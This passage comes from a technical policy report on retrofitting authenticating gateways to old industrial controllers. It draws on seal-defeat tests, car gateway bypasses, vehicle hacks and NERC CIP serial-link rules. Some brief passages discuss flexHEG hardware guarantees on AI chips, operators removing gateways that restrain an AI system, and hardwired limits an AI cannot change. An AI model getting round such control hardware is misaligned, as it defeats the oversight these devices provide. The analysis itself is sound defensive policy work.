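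Buyers should check which part of the product the certificate covers. A maker can have only the chip that stores the keys certified and run the filtering software on an ordinary processor outside that chip. An intruder could then change the filter's rules without touching the certified part.

Erasing a gateway's keys when someone tampers with it helps less in a retrofit than in a secure bank terminal, which is useless to a thief without its keys. The tank-side gateway stops passing commands when it loses its keys, but the PLC behind it has never needed a key, so an intruder inside the cabinet can connect to the PLC directly. Erasing the keys does stop the intruder from using them to send false readings to the control room. Protecting the pump as well would require cutting its power when the cabinet is opened and keeping it off until a technician arrives. That might be acceptable at a tank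 with a day's water in it, but not at a sewage station.

Seals are the usual way to reveal tampering, but they perform badly in tests. Roger Johnston's team tested more than 200 types, from plastic strips to electronic devices, at two US government laboratories, Los Alamos and later Argonne. The team found that one practised person with cheap, widely available tools could defeat them, usually within minutes, and that expensive high-technology seals were often no better than simple ones.

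In these tests, defeating a seal means opening it and then restoring or replacing it so that the usual inspection does not detect the tampering. Simply breaking a seal, which an inspector should notice, does not count. The testers were skilled and had time to practise, so the results do not show how often real intruders succeed. Johnston also found that inspectors did better when they knew how a particular seal might be attacked and had seen examples of tampered ones. The company could therefore gain more from training its technicians than from buying more expensive seals.

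He also proposed a seal he called "anti-evidence", which stores a secret at the start and erases it when someone opens the container. An intruder cannot restore the secret afterwards, whereas with an ordinary seal they only have to hide the damage. Tamper-responding boxes work the same way. A gateway could apply this principle by using its key to answer a daily question from the control room. If it could no longer answer, the staff would know that something had happened.

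### A guarded processor for AI chips

The most detailed recent design for a checking device held by an untrusted owner comes from computing. The 2025 flexHEG reports, by Petrie, Aarne, Dalrymple, Ammann and others, propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" for the chips that train and run AI models. An AI developer could use them to show others that it had followed agreed limits without revealing its private data.

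A guarantee processor monitors how the chip is used and checks that use against rules the parties can update. A secure enclosure protects the processor and the chip from tampering. The reports focus on an arrangement they call an interlock, in which the guarantee processor sits directly on the paths that carry data to and from the chip. This resembles an inline gateway, except that the enclosure surrounds the chip as well as the processor.

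That difference determines how much tamper response can achieve. If someone opens a flexHEG enclosure, the system can make the chip unusable, so the intruder gains nothing. An old PLC has no such mechanism. The nearest equivalent at the waterworks is a cabinet that contains the gateway, the PLC and the pump's contactor, and cuts the contactor's supply if forced open.

The reports' options for AI chips already in use range from firmware changes to new custom hardware. Of these two, only a firmware change leaves the installed chip in place, but it can be no more trustworthy than the chip's existing security. The interlock needs hardware designed for it. AI chips are recent enough that their makers can still supply new firmware, while many old PLCs no longer receive it.

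The flexHEG reports also assume a different opponent, the chip's owner, who has the chip in private for years and may have a strong motive to defeat the guard. The water company wants its gateways to work, so it can be trusted to inspect them itself. If a regulator required the gateways to restrain an AI system that the company preferred to leave unrestrained, the company's own inspections would no longer be enough. An independent party would have to inspect the gateways, or the enclosures would need protection closer to what the reports describe.

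### Inspecting 200 gateways

Half of the company's 200 gateways are in the control room and half are at the tanks. If a visit to a tank takes two hours including travel, as assumed earlier, and checking a gateway in the control room takes ten minutes, checking every gateway once takes about 217 hours and costs $21,700 at $100 an hour.

The table also gives the average time tampering would go unnoticed. If inspectors always spot it, this is half the interval between rounds. If they have a 50% chance of spotting it on each round, they miss it once on average before finding it, so the average time rises to one and a half intervals.

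| Interval between rounds | Hours a year | Cost a year | Time unnoticed, perfect inspectors | Time unnoticed, inspectors who miss half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 11,300 | $1.13 million | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| One month | 2,600 | $260,000 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Three months | 870 | $87,000 | 6 weeks | 4.5 months |
| One year | 217 | $22,000 | 6 months | 18 months |

Monthly rounds would cost $2.6 million over ten years, more than four times the $570,000 estimated for buying and fitting the gateways. If technicians already visit each tank every month, for instance to take water samples, the extra work might be only 15 minutes a site. The cost would then fall to about $50,000 a year. Technicians could make non-urgent rule changes on the same visits.

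An alarm on each cabinet costs less and alerts the control room to most break-ins within minutes. If each site has two false alarms a year and each needs a two-hour visit, the visits take 400 hours and cost $40,000. One full inspection a year to test the alarms brings the total to $62,000.

The alarm would probably report over the same line as everything else, and an intruder can cut that line before opening the cabinet. The control room therefore has to treat a long silence as a possible break-in. On lines that normally lose 1 to 3% of messages, it would need to wait for several missed replies in a row before sending someone to check.

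## Learning from car gateways and their bypass kits

Inspections like these work for a water company because it wants to keep its gateways, but many car owners and mechanics would rather not have gateways in cars. Carmakers began building them into new models in about 2018, and other companies soon sold devices to bypass them.

### One network for the radio and the brakes

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that run the engine, brakes, locks and lights. They exchange messages over shared wiring called the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. Each message carries some data and a number that identifies its type, and every unit on the wiring receives it. Like an old Modbus command, the message has a checksum but nothing to prove who sent it, so any device that reaches the wiring can imitate any unit.

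Researchers had been injecting such messages into cars since 2010, but critics objected that an attacker would need close physical access. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, answered that objection by attacking a 2014 Jeep Cherokee remotely through its touch-screen entertainment system. Some of these systems accepted connections from Sprint's mobile network, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws. From there the two researchers could send commands to the steering, brakes and transmission (Fortune, 2015). They demonstrated this from miles away with a journalist at the wheel, cutting the transmission and later the brakes. The Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

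Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015), or 1.5 million according to the announcement of a later talk by Miller and Valasek, in *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack*. The Jeep's entertainment system had the same weakness as the cellular router at the Polish wind farm, since both connected an outside network to one that controlled machinery.

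### What Fiat Chrysler's gateway blocks

A central gateway separates a car's outside connections from its driving controls. Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, put one in about half of its 2018 models and nearly 90% of its 2019 vehicles, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *Having trouble communicating with certain 2018 vehicles?* (2018). Until then, anyone who had figured out how the company's diagnostic functions worked could use them. Auto Service Professional (2020) describes the gateway as standing between the rest of the car and two entry points, the radio and the diagnostic connector. The diagnostic connector is the socket where mechanics plug in a scan tool, a handheld device that reads faults and runs tests.

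A scan tool that the gateway does not recognise can still read fault codes and live measurements. According to YOUCANIC's *FCA Secure (Firewall) Gateway Module Explained*, it cannot clear the codes, run active tests (such as switching a part on to see whether it works) or set up the car to accept a replacement part. For these jobs, it needs a code for that session from the manufacturer's servers.

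Dealers get the code through Fiat Chrysler's own tool. Independent garages use a service called AutoAuth, which copies the dealers' procedure. FCA US's *Security Gateway Module FAQ* (2024) lists a price of $50 a year for a shop with up to five employees, plus $2 for each additional employee. The garage registers its tool once and can then service any number of vehicles. However, the tool's maker must have signed a legal agreement with the company, according to FCA US's *AutoAuth High Level Overview* (2024).

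Once a scan tool has unlocked the gateway, it can do everything it could do on a car without one. The gateway authenticates the tool and its user, and filters commands from everybody else. It does not check the physical effects of commands, so malware on a registered scan tool could send any command the mechanic could.

Other manufacturers have followed with their own gateways. A table from Hunter, which makes garage equipment, lists them at Ford, Porsche and Hyundai from the 2018 model year, at Volkswagen and Audi from 2023, and at Jaguar Land Rover from 2026. Some need a Wi-Fi connection to unlock. The toolmaker Autel now lists AutoAuth at $50 a year for each vehicle brand, so a garage that repairs every make faces several fees and procedures.

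### The trade in bypass adapters

A bypass adapter restores the diagnostic connector's full access to the car. Modern Muscle Xtreme, an online parts shop, sells one for $69 on an ordinary product page, *Security Gateway Bypass Module by Z-Automotive*, and asks buyers to check local emissions law. The shop writes that only dealer tools can get past the gateway, but this overlooks AutoAuth.

The shop markets the adapter to people with tuning tools and code readers. Tuners want to change how the engine or other systems behave, and a registration scheme for repairers is of little use to them. Small garages and owners who work on their own cars mostly want to clear a fault code or finish a repair. YOUCANIC's *Diagnosing 2018 FCA Dodge Chrysler Jeep etc with Security Gateway Module*, written to promote a scanner, recommends an adapter to avoid the yearly subscription.

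At these prices, an adapter costs about as much as 17 months of the subscription. The restriction on tools probably matters more than the fee. Gendan's *FIAT Group Security Gateway*, a tool seller's guide, explains that low-cost diagnostic tools cannot access the manufacturer's servers, so their owners cannot pay to unlock the car and need either a more expensive tool or a bypass. Gendan also links the physical bypass to the first generation of the gateway, which suggests that later ones are harder to bypass.

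There seems to be no public count of cars fitted with an adapter. The risk from each adapter depends on what it bypasses. One that replaces the whole gateway presumably also reopens the route Miller and Valasek used, from the radio to the driving controls. An owner who only wanted to clear a warning light would then lose protection against attacks over the mobile network. A designer can reduce this risk by using a separate device to guard repair access, so that bypassing it leaves the outside connection protected.

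### European courts and the 2026 rules

In Europe, two independent repair chains, ATU and Carglass, sued Fiat Chrysler's Italian company over its conditions for access through the gateway, which were registration, a personal login to its server and a paid subscription. The company argued that it needed these conditions for cybersecurity, according to Loyens & Loeff's *European Court of Justice rules on access to vehicle data*. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the repairers because EU law listed the conditions a manufacturer could set, and the list did not include prior registration or an internet connection to the manufacturer's server.

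The Cologne court that had referred the case then prohibited the company's conditions. Osborne Clarke, the law firm that represented the repairers, reports in *Cologne Regional Court decides* (2024) that six cases against other manufacturers were still pending. Noerr, another law firm, reports in *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways, OBD access and RMI* that people read the ruling as a ban on any security measure that made independent access even slightly harder. Yet other EU rules required manufacturers to protect their cars from cyberattack.

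*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026) settles much of this conflict. It came into force on 23 June 2026 and lets manufacturers set stricter conditions for riskier work. The last column of the table gives a possible counterpart at the waterworks.

| Work on the car | What the manufacturer may require | Counterpart at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading fault codes or the identification number | Nothing | Reading the water level |
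| Testing actuators, resetting service lights, calibrating | Identity of the tool and the business, liability insurance, a log of each job | Changing the stopping level |
| Reprogramming a control unit | All of these, the employee's identity, and a live connection to the manufacturer's server | Loading a new PLC program |

Several details would suit an industrial gateway. Credentials for changing the car may expire after 24 hours, but most work needs no connection once the tool has them, so a technician could collect them before driving to a site with a poor signal. The toolmaker keeps the log and the repairer's identity, and the car manufacturer can ask for the identity only for purposes such as a liability claim or a tampering investigation. This prevents a manufacturer from using its security system to watch competing garages. A manufacturer may suspend access after serious misuse, but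 it must notify the approval authority, which reviews the reasons within 10 days and can order it to restore access.

Manufacturers are not allowed to charge for access through the car's own connectors, or to demand more from independent repairers than from their own dealers. Both rules remove reasons to buy an adapter, but tuners still have their own reasons to buy one.

EGEA (2026), the European association of garage equipment makers, welcomed the rules as a step towards a balanced framework. Noerr expects further disputes over whether particular gateways stay within the limits. It is too early to tell whether the rules will reduce demand for bypasses, because some duties have not begun. Manufacturers have until 23 December 2026 to start giving independent toolmakers the means to pair replacement parts with newer cars, and until June 2028 for work that depends on software updates.

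Another approach, used for American carmakers' most sensitive repairs, is to have an outside body vet the technician. NASTF, a US organisation that links manufacturers with independent technicians, does this for security work such as reprogramming immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its key. Twenty-one brands take part, and most transactions need a form showing that the customer agreed. These checks are hard for a thief to pass, but they would be excessive for work on a warning light.

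### Thefts through exposed wiring

In 2022, someone twice pulled at the trim and headlight wiring of a new Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, a cybersecurity consultant in London. Tabor thought it was vandalism. Two days after the second incident, the car was gone, and a neighbour's Toyota disappeared the same night, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Thieves Stealing Cars Through Headlight Hack*.

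He later found sellers advertising devices for cars from many manufacturers, at prices up to $5,400, according to The Drive's *Shadetree Hackers Are Stealing Cars by Injecting Code Into Headlight Wiring*. He bought one and took it apart with Ken Tindell, the chief technology officer of Canis Automotive Labs, and they published their findings in April 2023. The device imitated the unit that recognises the key. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-29389*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, the theft method works because the RAV4 automatically trusts messages from other units on its network.

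A message sent from the headlight would bypass a gateway like Fiat Chrysler's, because the headlight is connected to the car's internal network behind the gateway and anyone on the street can reach it. At the waterworks, a sensor cable that leaves the locked building would be a similar unguarded route.

### How common tampering becomes when it pays

The best figures on owners who remove a safeguard come from emissions controls on diesel pickups. A filter or catalyst in the exhaust protects other people's air, but removing it can improve the owner's mileage or power. Federal law forbids this tampering. The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions* reports that many retailers still openly advertised parts for it online and often escaped penalties, partly because regulators had too few staff.

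The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2021) estimated that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade. According to DieselNet, that is about 15% of the diesel trucks originally certified with such controls. The EPA cautions that its estimate covers only cases it investigated and does not measure how common tampering is. The estimate may include some trucks whose owners never installed the parts they bought, because investigators relied partly on sales records. But it leaves out every seller they did not find, so the true number is probably higher.

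In March 2020 the EPA settled with three companies in the north-western United States that sold defeat devices, which bypass pollution controls. The devices had caused at least 49 million pounds of excess emissions, according to EPA (2020). The threat of punishment has since weakened. In January 2026 the US Justice Department stopped bringing criminal cases over defeat devices, although civil penalties remain possible (E&E News, *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*). In March a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts, a convicted seller, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to the company's lawyers (Sidley, 2026). A gateway lasts through several changes of government, so its designer can't assume that today's penalties for bypassing it will still apply.

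### What applies to an industrial plant

The 15% figure comes from a setting where owners gained from removing a safeguard, other people bore the harm, and few were caught, and it is not a forecast for factories or waterworks. An operator required to restrain a profitable AI system would have a similar motive to remove the gateway, especially if it refused commands that raised output. Most water companies have little to gain from removing a gateway that keeps out intruders, but their technicians might still bypass it to finish a repair sooner, as car mechanics do.

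A market for bypasses needs many identical gateways. The water company's 200 units would not attract a seller, but a maker that sold 100,000 to spread the cost of formal verification would also create customers for a bypass. At an old plant, a technician may not need to buy one, since a short cable will reconnect the line. Authenticating pairs are harder to remove than a car's gateway, because if someone removes only the box at the tank, the PLC receives tagged messages and discards them. The pair restrains the company less than its staff, because the company can easily remove both boxes.

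Industrial sites are easier to supervise than cars because there are fewer owners, the sites have known addresses, and many operate under a licence that a regulator can withdraw. Suppose operators had bypassed gateways at 15 of 100 sites. An inspector who visited 20 sites at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one bypass, or about 80% if the inspector recognised only half of them. At the cost per visit assumed earlier, the 20 visits would cost $4,000, far less than checking several million pickups.

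Having fewer owners also means a single decision can remove many gateways. A pickup owner who tampers affects one truck, while a manager at the water company could order bypasses at all 100 sites. Owners of small wind and solar farms, such as the farms attacked in Poland, may be more like car owners, because their sites are unstaffed, their margins are thin and inspectors rarely visit. A rule requiring gateways at these farms would need either frequent checks or a gateway that the owner had no reason to remove.

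## Writing rules that also cover serial links

A rule that requires gateways has to define which equipment needs one. The definition in the North American electricity grid's mandatory cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, leaves out most serial traffic. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. They don't apply to waterworks, but a regulator drafting a waterworks rule could easily copy their wording.

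### How the definitions sort equipment

Under the first test in the CIP standards, a device is critical if its failure or misuse would harm grid equipment within 15 minutes in a way that could affect reliable operation, according to NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024), which compares the current wording with proposed changes. The owner must list such a device even if it has a backup.

Owners then grade groups of these devices as high, medium or low impact. Broadly, large control centres are high, major power stations and transmission substations are medium, and everything else is low. FERC approved a new version of the grading standard in March 2026 (FERC (2026)).

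Two further definitions depend on the type of connection. An electronic security perimeter is the "logical border surrounding a network" to which critical systems "are connected using a routable protocol". External routable connectivity is "the ability to access" a critical system from a device outside its perimeter "via a bi-directional routable protocol connection". A substation whose only link to the outside is a serial line has no external routable connectivity. If its relays also aren't connected to a routable network inside the substation, it needs no electronic perimeter either.

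Many duties for medium-impact systems apply only to those with external routable connectivity. The table compares two identical substations under the standards in force in 2026 and the monitoring standard that FERC approved in 2025.

| Duty | Substation on an IP link | Same substation on a serial link |
|---|---|---|
| Block unneeded traffic at the perimeter | Yes | No |
| Monitor traffic inside the perimeter | Yes | No |
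| Remove a departing employee's access within a day | Yes | No |
| Restrict physical access | At least one physical control, such as a card lock | Procedures are enough |
| Track security updates and change factory passwords | Yes | Yes |

The third row would have mattered at Maroochy, where the intruder was a contractor's former supervisor. The physical duty applies to serial sites only in a weaker form, even though a lock is their main protection.

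NERC's perimeter standard already extends beyond routable protocols to dial-up connections. Its newest version, *CIP-005-8*, requires authentication when someone dials in to a high- or medium-impact system, if the system is capable of it.

The IP substation is less protected than the table suggests. Like NERC's older *Reliability Standard CIP-005-6*, the perimeter standard exempts communication links between separate perimeters. It requires owners to permit only necessary traffic, which they can do with a list of allowed addresses. It does not require a gateway to check whether a command to open a breaker is genuine or safe.

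### How serial lines came to be left out

Under the early versions of the standards, a device could be a critical cyber asset only if it used a routable protocol to communicate beyond its perimeter or within a control centre, or if someone could dial in to it. A serial-only substation was therefore exempt from nearly all the cybersecurity requirements.

Critics reported that some utilities kept their serial lines, or went back to them, to stay outside the rules. There seems to be no count of how many did so. Utilities had an incentive to do this because adding one IP link could bring a whole substation under the standards.

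In 2013, engineers Adam Crain and Chris Sistrunk challenged the idea that serial links are harmless by sending malformed messages to DNP3 products from many makers. Much of the software mishandled the messages. The most serious cases were in master stations, the control-centre computers that poll the substations. A malformed reply from a field device could crash the master station or trap it in an endless loop until somebody restarted it.

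An intruder could exploit the flaw over serial lines as well as IP. A serial attack required physical access to the line or the field equipment, for instance by breaking into an unstaffed substation. Operators could then lose sight of every site that the master station supervised, not just the one attacked. This would not in itself cause a blackout, since relays keep working without the control centre.

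Most of the checks described so far apply to commands going out to the plant, but this attack arrives in the replies. A pair of authenticating gateways would reject false replies inserted on the line between them. They would pass replies from an intruder who had connected behind the substation's gateway, because that gateway would give them valid tags. The control-room gateway therefore also needs a filter that discards malformed replies, and the filter's software must be simple enough not to fail on them itself.

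Version 5 of the standards, which FERC approved in late 2013, replaced the earlier test with the impact grades. Serial devices then counted as critical systems, but the drafters made individual duties depend on connectivity. This raised new questions about connections that are part serial and part routable. Alrich (2015), a compliance consultant, first treated the subject as a question about serial lines and saw no problem with the definition of external routable connectivity until people working on substations raised it with him. Some substations use a multiplexer, which splits one routable link into several serial ones. Alrich (2017) argues that whether the devices behind it have external routable connectivity depends on what the multiplexer does with the traffic.

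### The case for the exemption

Someone on the internet cannot send a message directly down a serial line that has no converter or modem. An intruder has to reach the line or take over a computer at one end. It makes sense for a regulator with limited staff to deal first with equipment that strangers can reach from abroad.

Serial lines are also slow. The encryptors tested for the US government added about two seconds to each Modbus reply on the slowest lines. A rule that imposed such delays on a utility polling dozens of substations over one channel could make the grid less reliable.

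Cost and compatibility also matter. In 2008, FERC allowed exceptions from the first standards so that owners would not have to retire or replace long-lived equipment early, according to its *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal power agency, told FERC that adding a security control to one old system can affect how it works with others.

The cost argument is the strongest of these, and the remote access argument is weaker than it looks. Commands from a compromised control centre, as in the 2015 Ukrainian attack, travel over a serial line like any other commands. Crain and Sistrunk's findings also undermine the assumption that a break-in at a serial site harms only that site. For a small substation with no converter, the exemption may still be a reasonable use of limited money. The exemption is harder to defend for a large substation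 that differs from its neighbours only in the type of cable.

### What the 2025 and 2026 orders change

FERC has approved three sets of changes since mid-2025, and none of them closes the gap.

CIP-015-1 requires owners to monitor for unusual activity inside their networks as well as at the border. It covers all high-impact systems, but medium-impact ones only if they have external routable connectivity, according to FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025). Even at high-impact sites, it applies only to networks inside an electronic security perimeter, so it does not cover a purely serial link. FERC also told NERC to extend the monitoring to access-control equipment outside the perimeter.

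The second, Order No. 919 of March 2026, rewrites the standards for virtual machines, which are software copies of computers that share hardware. It does the most for serial equipment, through two changed definitions in the final draft that NERC published in 2024:

- Remote access by a person now includes access that the owner converts from a routable protocol to a non-routable one.
- Equipment that controls access now includes devices outside any perimeter that the owner uses for such a conversion.

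Under CIP-005-8, an engineer in an office who connects to an old high- or medium-impact relay through a serial converter will have to go through an intermediate computer. If the systems are capable of it, that computer must require at least two forms of identification, such as a password and a smart card. This narrows the gap in the rules for serial links, because remote staff often reach serial equipment through converters.

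However, the definition of remote access covers people and excludes process communication between systems. It therefore excludes the control centre's automatic polling and commands, and probably commands from an AI system running the grid. A serial line with no converter is unaffected.

These changes take effect in 2028. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as 1 April, although the formula in the order seems to give 1 July. Owners may adopt the changes early.

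Order No. 919 also changes how owners of old equipment claim exceptions. Until now, they have had to apply for approval and propose other protection. Under the new wording, "per system capability", an owner decides whether a device can comply. FERC accepted that the old process was slow, but found that the new one had no clear criteria and no express duty to provide other protection. It ordered NERC to add both, to collect reports from owners who use the exception, and to send the commission totals each year.

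In a retrofit, a gateway may authenticate commands for an old relay that cannot do so itself. If the exception depends only on what the relay can do, the owner has less reason to buy the gateway.

The drafters also left out time-sensitive traffic between protective relays. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-005-8* (2024) explains that filtering could delay a breaker that has to trip within a few cycles of the current. They did not exclude control-centre traffic, because it typically runs at intervals of two seconds or more and can tolerate the delay.

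The third change, CIP-003-11, covers low-impact systems, which are the majority. Its predecessor, CIP-003-9, took effect on 1 April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). CIP-003-11 requires owners to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) attributes the change to the risk that an attack on many small sites at once could do far more harm than their individual impact ratings suggest.

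That reasoning also applies to serial sites, but FERC describes the threat as one to "distributed, externally routable assets", and the detection duty has the same limit. The commenter Michael Ravnitzky wanted explicit requirements against intruders who move from weak sites to critical ones. FERC approved the standard unchanged, expecting the new controls and NERC's planned work to address some of that concern.

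### Two rules without a routing test

The IEC 62443 standard covers links whether or not they are routable. An owner divides the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs. The channels between zones are called conduits, and a serial cable can be one. The owner sets a target level from 1 to 4 for each zone and conduit, based on how capable an attacker it should withstand.

Under this scheme, the waterworks' owner would have to assess the serial line but could give it a low target. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

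National laws implementing the European Union's 2022 NIS2 directive require most medium-sized and large companies in energy, drinking water and waste water to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect their network and information systems. The directive's definition of such systems includes any device that processes digital data automatically under a program, so it covers a PLC however it is connected. But a company could argue that a locked cabinet is a proportionate measure for a serial PLC, and the national authority would have to judge the claim case by case.

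Polish grid operators went the other way and required serial links to wind farms, which did not keep out the attackers of 2025.

### Drafting a duty around the actuator

NERC's first test, the harm that a device could do, is a better starting point than its second. As an exercise, a regulator could keep the first and replace the second with a question about whether anyone can operate the equipment from outside the site:

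1. This duty covers any actuator that could cause a listed harm before staff could reach the site and stop it, if anyone outside the site can operate it, reprogram its controller or falsify its readings.
2. The owner shall verify the sender of every such command, program or reading before the equipment acts on it.
3. The owner shall fit a limit that prevents the listed harm and that no message from outside the site can change.
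4. The owner shall assess together all the sites that one stolen key, account or line could reach.
5. An owner may use other protection only if neither the equipment nor a device added in front of it can comply, and shall report each case to the regulator.

Suppose the regulator lists two harms for waterworks: a tank overflowing and a town losing its water. The pump takes 25 minutes to raise the water from 450 cm to the brim, so an overflow would fall outside NERC's 15-minute window. If a technician needs an hour to arrive, the draft rule covers the pump, because the tank could overflow before then. The serial line, the backup radio and any spare port connected to the outside would all need authentication, while the hand switch would still be secured with locks.

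Clause 3 requires something like the float switch near the top of the tank, but that switch is too high to prevent a flood through the open inspection hatch. The clause should therefore apply "in every condition of the plant, including maintenance". During the repair, the crew could fit a lower switch or disconnect the pump from remote control.

The second harm shows why clause 4 is needed. If an intruder stops one pump, a tank holding a day's water gives staff time to drive out and restart it, so the duty would not cover that site considered on its own. If the intruder stops the pumps at all 100 sites, four technicians working around the clock at two hours a visit could reach only 48 in a day, and the other 52 towns would run dry. The company would then need a low-level switch at each site that starts the pump regardless of commands from the control room. The high float switch could still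 stop the pump.

The table shows what happens under each of the two approaches when an owner changes the equipment, supposing NERC had graded the waterworks medium impact.

| Change | NERC's connection test | Draft duty |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an IP link with a serial line | Filtering duty ends | No change |
| Put a converter on the serial line | Login rules for remote staff from 2028, and perhaps more | No change |
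| Remove the remote link altogether | Filtering duty ends | Duty ends if no other route from outside remains |
| Fit an independent float switch | No change | Meets clause 3 for overflow |

Under the draft, an owner cannot avoid the duty by switching to a serial line, but can avoid it by removing remote control, which also removes the risk. The duty also works when an AI system runs the plant, because the system could not change the limit in clause 3, even though it would pass the check in clause 2.

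The cost is much higher than that of the rules FERC has approved. The earlier estimate for authentication at the 100 sites was $570,000. Assuming two level switches, relays and fitting cost $1,000 a site, the total is $670,000. FERC expects CIP-003-11 to cost a small utility about $34,000. The two rules require different work, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a regulator might prefer to start with the largest sites.

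Owners would also have a reason to understate the harm their equipment could do. Under the first CIP standards, power companies decided which of their own assets were critical, and in 2009 NERC's security chief questioned why so many had listed none. NERC later replaced that choice with fixed thresholds. The draft would need fixed thresholds too, such as the number of homes a tank supplies.

An inspector would then have to test the protection instead of reading a network diagram. At the waterworks, that could mean isolating the pump motor, raising the float by hand, sending a real "start" command from the control room and watching whether the contactor closes. The test takes a few minutes at one tank but would take far longer at a refinery with hundreds of interacting valves, and a regulator would need engineers who understood the process.
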